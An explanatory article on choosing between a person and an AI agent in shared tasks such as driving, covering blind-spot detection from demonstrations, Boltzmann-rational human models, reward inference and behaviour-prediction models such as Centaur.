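# Modelling the human as a fallible black box when deciding who should be in control, the person or the AI agent

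## What does it mean to treat a human as a fallible black box?

In joint execution, a person and an AI system share one task and pass control back and forth. The usual example is a car that drives itself on some stretches and gives the wheel to a person on others. This requires a hand-over rule, which picks who acts in each situation and depends on some estimate of what each side is good at. Engineers can test the software in millions of trials, but they can't do that with a person. One way around this is to treat the person as a fallible black box. Engineers assume nothing about what the person wants or how the person thinks. They record what the person does, and use the record to estimate where the person tends to go wrong and where the person notices things that the software misses.

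Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) worked out this approach in detail in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. The six researchers, from MIT and Microsoft Research, studied software that learns in a simulator and then has to work outside it. Their terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns from rewards over many trials, and one driving example introduces nearly all of them.

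### A driver that has never met an ambulance

The agent is the AI system that acts in the task. Here it is a program that drives along a three-lane highway and at each step stays in its lane, moves left or moves right. The state is the situation at one moment, which the agent receives as a list of features. In the driving experiment of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the list has 106 yes-or-no entries. Five give the agent's lane. Cars, trucks and ambulances have 27 entries each, which locate the nearest ones in the agent's lane and on either side. The last 20 describe trees, which are irrelevant to driving.

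A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The reward is a number that scores each step. A collision might get a large negative reward, and steady progress a small positive one. The immediate reward is a poor guide on its own, because an action can look fine now and cause a crash three seconds later. The Q-value also counts later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines it as the total reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 15 steps away counts for 0.86 of its original value. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value that any policy could achieve.

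Suppose that the simulator contains cars and trucks but no ambulances. The ambulance entries read "no" throughout training, so the agent learns a policy that takes the same action whatever those entries show. In this sense, the agent has learned to ignore a feature. On a real highway, its sensors may detect an ambulance, but the agent drives on as if the ambulance were any other vehicle.

The person in the example has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. She recognises an ambulance and gets out of its way, but she is uncomfortable around large trucks and drives badly near them. The agent has a set of her demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions she took in them. The recordings don't include rewards.

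### Four claims about the person

The phrase "fallible black box" bundles together several claims about her, and any of them can be true without the rest.

Engineers call a system a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. People more often apply the term to AI systems, but here it applies to the human and concerns what the designers know about that person. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human-robot interaction, defines the black-box option as fitting a policy directly to a person's observed behaviour, in contrast to models that also assume the person is pursuing a reward. The term doesn't imply that the person makes mistakes, since a flawless driver whose reasoning nobody can inspect is also a black box. A designer can also model a fallible driver without treating them as a black box. Ramakrishnan and colleagues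 note that Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein had already studied hand-overs in 2016 on the assumption that the system has perfect models of both sides.

Noise is the claim that the person makes random errors, which no available feature predicts. For example, a driver might handle trucks and ambulances equally well but move in a random direction on one step in five. If tiredness caused these errors, adding it to the feature list would mean they were no longer random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "suboptimal", so a "20% suboptimal" person departs at random from the best policy in 20% of demonstrations. The label is slightly unfortunate, since systematic errors are suboptimal too.

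A blind spot is a recognisable kind of state in which an actor makes systematic, costly errors. The 2019 definition puts a number on "costly". Write $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy in the real world, $Q^*$ for its Q-values and $\pi_h$ for the person's policy. A state $s$ in the person's blind spot then satisfies

$$Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, \pi_h(s)) > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the designers choose. The agent's blind spots satisfy the same inequality with its own policy $\pi_a$ in place of $\pi_h$. To take invented numbers, if dropping back behind a truck is worth 8 and squeezing past it is worth −30, the driver who squeezes past loses 38, and any sensible threshold will catch that. If changing lane is worth 8 and staying put is worth 7.5, the difference is a matter of taste. Nobody can compute the gap directly, since both the true Q-values and the person's policy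 are unknown. The formula fixes the target, and the estimation has to get at it by other means.

A driver with a blind spot for trucks may make the same mistake near every truck and none anywhere else, so her errors are entirely predictable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a simulated person of this kind.

The definition also leaves open why the errors happen. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) uses "blind spot" more narrowly, for errors that arise because the actor cannot observe some feature of the situation. It classes limited practice, slow reactions and carelessness as sources of execution error. So a driver who sees the truck clearly but has never learned to overtake one has a blind spot by the 2019 definition but not by the 2021 one. The difference hardly matters when choosing who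 should drive right now, because she is the wrong choice near trucks either way. It matters a good deal for helping her improve, because a warning light would fix the problem for a driver who can't see the truck, but this driver needs lessons.

The person and the agent have complementary abilities when the person does better than the agent in some states and worse in others. Two fallible actors don't necessarily meet this condition. If the agent drove badly near trucks as well as near ambulances, the person would never be the worse driver, and the best hand-over rule would be to let her drive all the time. Their abilities can also be complementary even if the person has no blind spot. Someone who slips on one step in five but knows what a siren means is worse than the agent in ordinary traffic and better when an ambulance appears.

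### Three overlapping worlds

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn the example into a formal problem by defining three environments.

| World | Vehicles on the road | Who acts there | What the designers have from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Cars, trucks | The agent, in training | Plentiful states and actions, plus the agent's Q-values |
| Demonstration world | Cars, ambulances | The person | A limited set of states and actions |
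| Real world | Cars, trucks, ambulances | Whichever side the hand-over rule picks | Nothing before deployment |

The demonstration world is a restricted version of reality in which the person is comfortable, such as roads with no large vehicles. It overlaps with the simulator in ordinary car traffic, where either the person or the agent can drive. All three worlds share the same actions, rewards and dynamics, so a lane change has the same effect in each. Only the set of states differs. This formulation doesn't address errors in the simulator's dynamics, such as incorrect braking distances.

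The setup rests on a fairly long list of assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally in every state that it meets in the simulator.
- Its errors elsewhere come only from features that it learned to ignore. Where its picture of the situation is complete, it acts optimally.
- Nobody can inspect the person's policy. Demonstrations are the only evidence about it, and they may contain errors.
- Some subset of the features on the agent's list roughly explains what the person does.
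- Some features on the list correlate with the blind spots of each side. The list can be incomplete. If a noisy feature picks up only 30% of ambulances, the authors point out, the agent can still learn to give the person control in those states.
- The two sides have no blind spots in common.

The assumption that the person and the agent share no blind spots is the easiest to violate. For example, neither training setting includes an ambulance coming up behind a truck. In that situation the agent ignores the ambulance and the person mishandles the truck, but the formulation has no category for a state in which neither should be driving.

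The method requires the agent to act optimally in simulation. This is a strong requirement, but engineers can at least test it, because the simulator supplies rewards. It also gives the method its only fixed standard, because if the agent is assumed to be right, a person who would do something much worse in the same simulated state must be wrong.

The claim that every agent error traces back to an ignored feature is harder to check, and recent problems with driverless cars suggest that it may be too simple. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, cited vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares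 and traffic cones. Morrison called this an "inability to detect and appropriately respond", which describes two separate failures. The 2019 assumption fits a car that gives flashing lights no weight, but not one that takes them into account and still picks a bad manoeuvre. A method that looks only for ignored features could miss the second failure. These cars also have no driver to take the wheel, so remote staff would have to take over, and Axios mentions hiring more of them as one way for the companies to respond.

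### From a perfect oracle to a fallible helper

The ambulance example comes from an earlier paper with a much more flattering view of the human. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) gave their agent an "oracle", a helper that had an optimal policy for the real world and could judge whether any action in any state was acceptable. The agent also had a different defect, in that it lacked the features needed to tell certain states apart. For example, it could not tell an ambulance from a big white car, as Matheson (2019) explained for MIT News in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*.

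The oracle could give corrections, letting the agent drive and stepping in whenever the agent did something unacceptable. It could also give demonstrations, driving while the agent compared each action with its own. Corrections show directly whether the agent's choice was acceptable, but a demonstration reveals only an action mismatch, a state where the two would act differently, and both actions might be fine. The agent learned from this feedback to predict its own blind spots and to ask the oracle for an action when it expected one.

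One test used a version of the game Flappy Bird with an oracle that objected only to seriously bad actions. An agent that never asked for help scored about −316 on average. An agent that had learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored about −125. An agent that always asked scored about +13.

Asking for help every time won easily, as it should when the helper is never wrong and the only reason not to ask is to save the helper's time. The 2019 paper instead assumed that the helper "has its own blind spots and noise in execution". Asking for help can now make things worse, for instance when the agent gives up control just as a truck pulls alongside. The hand-over rule therefore has to compare the risk that the agent is wrong with the risk that the person is wrong, which requires a second model, one of the person. The agent's defect also became easier to address, because the agent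 now has the ambulance entries but gives them no weight, and the person's behaviour can reveal which entries deserve some.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that the helper could be any autonomous agent, though they had a human in mind. In their experiments, the helper was a second program trained in the demonstration world. Temming noted in *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance*, a report for *Science News*, that all the tests had taken place in virtual worlds and that a real-world trial was still to come.

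Ramakrishnan's (2019) doctoral thesis at MIT combined this work with separate research on why people err. The first part uses human feedback to discover agent errors, and the last covers joint execution, where the person and the agent can both perceive the whole scene but each attends to only some of it. The middle part presents a model that infers whether a person's mistakes come from a flawed view of the world or from other causes, such as noise or too little training. The model has to approximate how the person makes decisions, so this part of the thesis does not treat the person as a black box.

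## Why not assume that the person is pursuing a goal rationally?

The main rival to the black-box model starts from the idea that people usually want something and are fairly good at getting it. A driver wants to arrive quickly without crashing, and a designer who knows that can predict a good deal of her driving without recording any of it. Nobody thinks that people are perfect, so most versions add some randomness. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β sets how random the choices are:

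$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\beta)}$$

The sum runs over all the actions available in state $s$. When β is close to zero, the person almost always picks the best action. When β is very large, all actions become about equally likely. (Many papers multiply by β instead of dividing, so a larger value means a more rational person.) *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes this formula as the most popular model of random choice in work that infers people's goals. It also appears in the off-switch game, a model of whether an agent should let a person shut it down.

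For the driver near a truck, dropping back is worth 8 and squeezing past is worth −30. If β is 10, their weights are exp(0.8) ≈ 2.23 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, so she squeezes past about 2% of the time. The table adds a second value of β and the harmless choice between changing lane (worth 8) and staying put (worth 7.5).

| Choice | Cost of the worse action | Chance of the worse action, β = 10 | Chance of the worse action, β = 40 |
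|---|---|---|---|
| Drop back or squeeze past | 38 | 2% | 28% |
| Change lane or stay | 0.5 | 49% | 50% |

So the model predicts that the worse an error is, the less often a person makes it. This fits many human mistakes, since people waver between near-equal options and seldom do something disastrous by accident. But it doesn't fit a blind spot, where a person makes serious errors consistently. With two actions, the model gives the worse one a probability below 50% for every positive β, so it can't describe a driver who squeezes past nine trucks out of ten.

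Fitting β to her record doesn't help. Suppose that engineers record 100 choices in which the worse action would cost 38. She gets all ten choices near trucks wrong and the other 90 right. The best-fitting β is about 17, which gives her a 10% chance of error in each of these states. That matches her overall error rate, but it greatly underestimates her errors near trucks and overestimates them everywhere else. A hand-over rule that used this model would have no basis for singling out trucks.

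### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same assumption in the other direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy, while the inverse version starts with demonstrations and looks for the reward that best explains them. The designer writes down a reward with adjustable weights θ, perhaps one for speed and one for distance from other cars. For each setting of the weights, the program works out how likely the modelled person would be to take the recorded actions, and it keeps the setting that makes them most likely. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write this as

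$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model of the person, usually the Boltzmann one. The attraction is that goals carry over to new situations better than habits do. An agent that knows what the driver wants can plan for it on an unfamiliar road, whereas a copy of her past actions may be useless there. A known difficulty is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

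Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered this approach for their helper and rejected it in a couple of sentences. They wrote that it assumes the demonstrator is optimising some reward, which doesn't apply to a helper with human characteristics. They instead used behaviour cloning, training a model to predict the person's action from the state. Their reason doesn't quite fit one of their two test tasks, a fruit-catching game in which the simulated "human" had itself learned by maximising reward.

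A better reason is that inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what reward a person is pursuing. In this setup the reward is the same for everyone, and the designers want to know where the person fails to achieve it. A program that explains everything she does by her goals will tend to treat consistent errors as preferences. If she squeezes past every truck, the reward that best explains her record may be one that favours being close to trucks. Her driving would be perfect by that standard, so the model would not show the error.

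### Can the formula be repaired?

A defender of structured models can reply that the fault lies in the Boltzmann formula and not in the idea of a goal. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) criticize how the formula treats repeated errors. In their example, a person walks to work each day by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but she takes A four days in a row. If the model already includes her goal of getting to the office, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as before, because it treats each departure from the best action as an independent accident.

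Their repair applies the randomness to whole policies instead of separate choices. With β written as above, the probability that a person has policy π is

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(J(\pi)/\beta)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from following π. The modelled person in effect draws one policy and sticks to it. The agent starts with these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule each time the person acts, so after four days of route A it expects route A again. If the designers know the reward, they need no human data before they start.

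Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy version of the Boltzmann model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the next action no better than random guessing. The policy version did almost as well as behaviour cloning. The cloned model had trained on a separate set of human games, whereas the policy version learned about each player only from the game in progress, which lasted under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the ordinary Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, we shouldn't expect it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone, as inverse reinforcement learning requires.

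Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cook alongside a simulated partner cloned from human data. Agents trained with the policy version outperformed those trained with the Boltzmann model. Agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, although learning a partner's habits was supposed to be the advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

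The repair only partly handles blind spots. A driver who mishandles trucks but rarely meets one loses little expected reward, so the model gives her policy a reasonable starting probability and can learn the habit after seeing it a few times. If the highway is full of trucks, the model gives the same policy a very low starting probability. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may do badly with very suboptimal people. Someone also still has to observe the driver near a truck, which the 2019 setup doesn't allow before deployment.

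*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a smaller change, letting β vary with the state. The driver could then have a low β in light traffic and a high one near trucks. The model still couldn't represent someone who squeezes past nine times in ten, but it could show that she is unreliable near trucks, which is most of the information a hand-over rule needs.

### How much does a wrong model of the person matter?

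Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so structured models are only worth using if small errors do limited damage. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. They measure the gap between the real person and the assumed model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of recordings, there is a possible person who is as close as you like to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half its maximum possible value.

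The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it does seem contrived. Their second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never push them towards vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence, where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the human model's error, as measured by this divergence, therefore halves the bound on the squared error. The condition doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

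Hong and colleagues' experiments mostly support the hopeful view that small errors in the human model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. This held in small grid worlds, where simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too much about immediate rewards. It also held in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, where simulated people misjudged the engine or were still learning. They then recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They started with a model of near-optimal play and moved it towards this policy in steps, and the inferred reward improved as the model did. This test was fairly easy, though, because the only unknown in the reward was the horizontal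 position of the pad. Pooling the recordings also hides differences between the players.

Chan and colleagues studied larger errors, using only simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check what a program infers about it. Their simulated people could be shortsighted, overoptimistic, too confident that they could control random events, or biased in several other ways. When the inference program treated such a person as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid world, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the bigger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The program, assuming she is Boltzmann-rational, infers that the far reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

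The program often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Mistaking one form of shortsightedness for another also worked better than the Boltzmann assumption. Some biases made people's goals easier to infer. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whichever reward she was pursuing, and the program gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. When she planned three steps ahead, her behavior differed more between rewards, and the program gained about 0.70.

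These results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues, since using a Boltzmann model for a very shortsighted person is not a small error. For hand-overs, the agent can identify the person's type correctly only if that type is on its list. Neither shortsightedness nor optimism would explain a problem specific to trucks.

An agent can also be wrong about which options the person noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never saw the cheaper, larger pack beside them. An agent that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their grid-world simulations, some mistakes of this kind cancelled out on average, but in the worst cases the agent's estimate shifted strongly towards the opposite of the true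 reward. Similarly, a driver who never saw the truck hasn't chosen to squeeze past it, and a model that treats her action as a choice will learn something false about her. A cloned policy avoids that particular mistake because it only records that she tends to keep going.

### What black boxes miss

Assuming nothing about the person also has a drawback, which Swamy and colleagues found in a driving task. The agent's car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A person is driving behind it, in the middle or left lane. The agent's best move is to pull into the left lane in front of the person, who will slow down to make room. To plan this, the agent has to predict how the person will react to a manoeuvre it hasn't made yet.

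One driving study compared two kinds of human model. The black box was a neural network that predicted the person's next moves from the recent history and the agent's plan. The "theory of mind" model assumed that the person maximises a reward based on features such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and learned the weight of each feature from data. Both models first learned from recordings of the person driving alone. Because those recordings contain no reactions to other drivers, the network's predictions barely changed when the agent's plan did. The agent therefore expected the person to carry on whatever it did, and planned to wait and merge behind them.

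More data didn't fix this. Because the agent kept waiting, the person never had to make room, and the new recordings still contained no strong reactions for the network to learn from. The network improved only when it was trained on examples of the person responding to an ideal agent that did pull in front, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model. The structured model predicted from the start that the person would slow down, because it was built on the assumption that people avoid collisions.

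The first comparison favoured the structured model, since the simulated person behaved exactly as that model assumed. Swamy and colleagues then broke the assumptions by simulating drivers who had a restricted view, planned only one step ahead, or aggressively tried to stay in front of the agent. The structured model still did surprisingly well, and the black box matched it in most cases but didn't outperform it. The researchers acknowledge that this was partly luck. With the aggressive driver, the structured model wrongly predicted that she would slow down, which led the agent into a bold merge that happened to help later. They expect a black box to do better in general if it gets enough of the right data.

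In joint execution only one side drives at a time, so predicting the person's reaction to the agent matters less than it does in this merge, but extrapolation still matters a lot. The 2019 method learns from a person who drives on roads without trucks, and then has to predict what she would do near one. A structured model can at least base its prediction on her goals, though it will predict that she drives well near a truck. The black box can use only the patterns it learned from ordinary traffic. Neither is a good substitute for watching her near a few trucks. Swamy and colleagues suggest combining the two, relying mostly on assumptions about goals when data are scarce and shifting to a more flexible model as recordings accumulate.

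### Does a much larger record solve the problem?

If black boxes fail for lack of data, one response is to collect far more of it, from many people and many tasks. The chess model Maia does this for a single game. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tries it for psychology experiments in general. Its model, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on text transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next.

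Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. This means that it gave the choice a person actually made a typical probability of 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It also kept its lead when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a two-option gambling game. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data, it beat the original Llama, but they had no specialised model for comparison.

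Predicting a person's next choice, however, is easier than it sounds. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, until the odds reverse without warning halfway through. A model that always predicts that players will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, because people mostly do. But if that model plays the game itself, it never switches machines. When Centaur played using its own previous choices as input, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The benchmark was a simple simulated learner, not human players.

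Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it hadn't trained on. Players must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted human choices less well than a specialised model did, and when it played alone it made many more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own, with better results. In one gambling task it scored about 54 points on average, against about 53 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce how people's choices change with the number of turns left. Both findings can be true, since a model can match the average score and still get the pattern of choices wrong. The pattern matters more for hand-overs, because a driver who takes the wheel will act for many steps in a row. A model that expects her to carry on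 as before will score well until she has to swerve.

Other critics found that Centaur lacks some ordinary human limits. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. This is a serious flaw in any model meant to predict where people fail.

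Much of the remaining dispute is about whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, one that would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. That is a strong objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters much less here, because a hand-over rule requires only a prediction of what the person will do. Namazova and colleagues agree that an opaque simulator can be useful as long as its behaviour is realistic. Even a sympathetic paper, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), says researchers must keep checking such simulators against human data they haven't been trained on.

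In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on simulated participants supplied by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments they had held back, and found that theories built from simulated data can apply to real people. The tasks were choices between two options described in text. Centaur handles only experiments that can be put into words, which excludes overtaking a truck at speed, so engineers who want to know how a particular driver copes with trucks still have to record her driving.

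## How are a person's strengths and errors inferred from demonstrations?

A recording of someone driving contains states and actions, but it doesn't label the actions as right or wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues infer these labels by comparing the person with the agent. Where the two would act differently, one of them may be making a mistake, and the method is meant to identify which. The researchers first find features that matter to the person but that the agent has learned to ignore. They then use these features to label errors, and train one classifier to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the person's.

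### Finding what the agent ignores

Step one starts by cloning the person with logistic regression. This simple model gives every feature a weight for each action, adds up the weights of the features present, and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_a \cdot \phi(s))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(w_{a'} \cdot \phi(s))}$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. If the driver moves left whenever an ambulance comes up behind her, the entry for an ambulance in that position gets a large weight for "move left". The method estimates which features she uses by keeping every feature with a non-zero weight. This is only a useful filter if training includes a penalty that pushes useless weights to exactly zero. Otherwise, almost every weight ends up slightly above or below zero, and its feature is kept.

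The filter is meant to remove distractor features, which differ between the simulator and the real world but don't affect how to act. Suppose the trees are green in the simulator and red on the roads where the person drives. A program that flagged anything unfamiliar would flag every real state, because red trees are everywhere. But the driver doesn't steer differently because of them, so tree colour gets no weight. In the driving experiment, skipping this step left the person in control all the time.

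Redundant features get through the filter and need a further check. Suppose that the agent judges the distance to the car in front with a proximity sensor, and has learned to ignore a car detector that uses camera images. The clone may give weight to the camera detector, because it helps to predict when the driver changes lane. But the agent isn't missing anything, since the proximity sensor already supplies much the same information. The method removes such features by greedy elimination:

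1. Train a model to predict the person's recorded actions from the agent's features plus those that the clone uses, and note its accuracy.
2. Leave out one of the added features, retrain the model and note the new accuracy. Do this for each added feature in turn.
3. If the best of these accuracies is no worse than the original one, drop the feature in question for good. Break ties at random.
4. Repeat until every removal lowers the accuracy.

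For example, the full model might predict 92% of her actions. The camera detector is dropped if the model still predicts 92% without it, while an ambulance feature is kept if accuracy falls to 81% without it. The features that are kept are the missing features, which help explain the person's actions but which the agent doesn't use.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that removing features one at a time can fail when several matter as a group, although enough features survived in their experiments. Rare events may be a bigger problem. If 100 of 500 recorded steps contain a single ambulance, each of the 27 ambulance entries is active in about four steps on average, so removing one will usually change the accuracy by less than a percentage point. With so little data, the procedure could easily drop an entry that matters.

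It can also keep an irrelevant feature. If the recorded ambulances passed mostly where trees stand close to the road, the tree entries would help to predict when the driver moves over. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. The program multiplies the features by a table of learned weights before the policy uses them. The weights in each row must add up to one, so giving one feature more weight leaves less for the others. When a robot learns to pick up a green block, the positions of other blocks may correlate with the expert's movements, but they predict those movements less reliably than the green block's position does, so they tend to receive less weight.

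Robots trained this way performed better than those trained with rival methods when the table, lighting or blocks changed. The improvement was 30% or more according to the paper's abstract, but about 9% according to its introduction. Parekh and colleagues assume that the expert is right and want the robot to copy her, so they don't need to compare her features with another actor's. Like the 2019 method, theirs requires someone to have already divided the scene into usable features, such as the positions of separate objects.

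### Whose mistake was it?

Step two begins in the simulator, where the agent acts optimally by assumption. For each simulator state, the clone predicts what the person would do, and the method works out how much that action would cost:

$$\Delta Q(s) = Q_a(s, \pi_a(s)) - Q_a(s, \hat\pi_h(s))$$

$Q_a$ stands for the agent's Q-values from training, $\pi_a$ for its policy and $\hat\pi_h$ for the clone. If the difference exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, the state counts as one of the person's blind spots.

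Demonstrations are harder to label because they come without Q-values and either the person or the agent could be wrong. When their actions differ, the method checks whether any missing feature is active, meaning that its value in that state is 1. If one is, such as an ambulance entry, the person is probably reacting to something the agent ignores, so the mismatch counts against the agent. If none is, there is no sign that the agent is overlooking anything, so the mismatch counts against the person as a probable random slip.

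| Source of the state | What the comparison shows | Label for the person | Label for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Her predicted action costs more than ε | Blind spot | Safe |
| Simulator | Her predicted action costs ε or less | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | The actions match | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | The actions differ and a missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |
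| Demonstration | The actions differ and no missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |

These rules don't require anyone to know the right action in a demonstration, so some labels will be wrong. If the driver makes a mistake while an ambulance is nearby, the mismatch counts against the agent. If the driver and the agent would both drive into a flooded underpass, their actions match and the state counts as safe. A warning that consists of something being absent, such as a traffic light that has gone dark, triggers the rule only if the list has an entry for "light off".

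The rules for demonstrations also have no equivalent of ε, so a harmless difference counts as much as a dangerous one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect this to inflate the number of blind spots, and argue that the resulting hand-overs will be conservative. But if the person is fallible, a wrongly inferred blind spot can give her control in a state that the agent would have handled better.

### How common are the blind spots?

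The simulator can produce as many states as the designers want, whereas demonstrations are scarce. Suppose there are 100,000 simulator states, 30% of them marked as human blind spots, and 500 demonstration states, 20% of them marked as agent blind spots. Pooling them would give 30,000 examples of human blind spots and only 100 of agent blind spots. A classifier trained on this mixture would learn that the agent is almost never wrong, just because most of the states came from the simulator.

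The method therefore estimates how common each kind of state is in the real world. Let $\alpha_h$ be the share of real states that are blind spots of the person, $\alpha_a$ the share that are blind spots of the agent, and $\alpha_n$ the share in which either can act. The method assumes that the simulator contains only human blind spots and states where either can act, and that the demonstration world contains only agent blind spots and states where either can act. It also assumes that their relative frequencies are realistic within each world. With the shares above, this gives

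$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_n} = 0.30, \qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a + \alpha_n} = 0.20, \qquad \alpha_h + \alpha_a + \alpha_n = 1$$

The first equation gives $\alpha_h = (0.30/0.70)\,\alpha_n \approx 0.429\,\alpha_n$, and the second gives $\alpha_a = (0.20/0.80)\,\alpha_n = 0.25\,\alpha_n$. The three shares add up to $1.679\,\alpha_n$, which must equal 1. So about 59.6% of real states are safe for both sides, 25.5% are human blind spots and 14.9% are agent blind spots. The two blind-spot shares are lower than 30% and 20% because the real world contains both kinds of blind spot, while each of the other worlds contains only one.

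The result depends heavily on the assumption that situations occur at realistic frequencies. Designers often fill a simulator with difficult situations to give the agent enough practice. If they added trucks until 60% of simulator states were human blind spots, the equations would give 54.5% human blind spots, 9.1% agent blind spots and 36.4% neither. The estimated share of agent blind spots would fall by more than a third, even though nothing about ambulances had changed. The equations also leave out the person's slips, so a demonstration state that counts against her in the labels is still treated as one where either side can act.

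Joint blind spots, such as the ambulance behind a truck, would add a fourth unknown to the equations, and neither data source contains such states. Suppose that trucks cause trouble for the person in 30% of real states, that ambulances cause trouble for the agent in 20%, and that the two are independent. Then 24% of states are blind spots for the person alone, 14% for the agent alone, 6% for both and 56% for neither. A simulator without ambulances would still show 30% human blind spots, and demonstrations without trucks would still show 20% agent blind spots. The designers would see the same data as before, even though neither the person nor the agent could handle that 6% of real states.

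### Training the two classifiers

The next step is oversampling, which means repeating some labelled examples until the mixture matches the estimated shares. The 30,000 human blind spots make up 25.5% of the mixture, so the agent's 14.9% share is about 17,500 examples. Each of the 100 original agent blind spots therefore appears about 175 times. Repetition gives these states more weight in the classifier's training, but it doesn't add any ambulance situations that are missing from the recordings.

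The method then trains two random forests, one for the person and one for the agent. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples, and averages their predictions. Each forest here receives the agent's own features plus the missing ones, and returns the probability that a state is a blind spot. The researchers chose the settings with the best average F1 score in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. The F1 score penalises both missed blind spots and false alarms. If copies of one state end up in both the training and the test portions, the forest can score well just by memorising that state.

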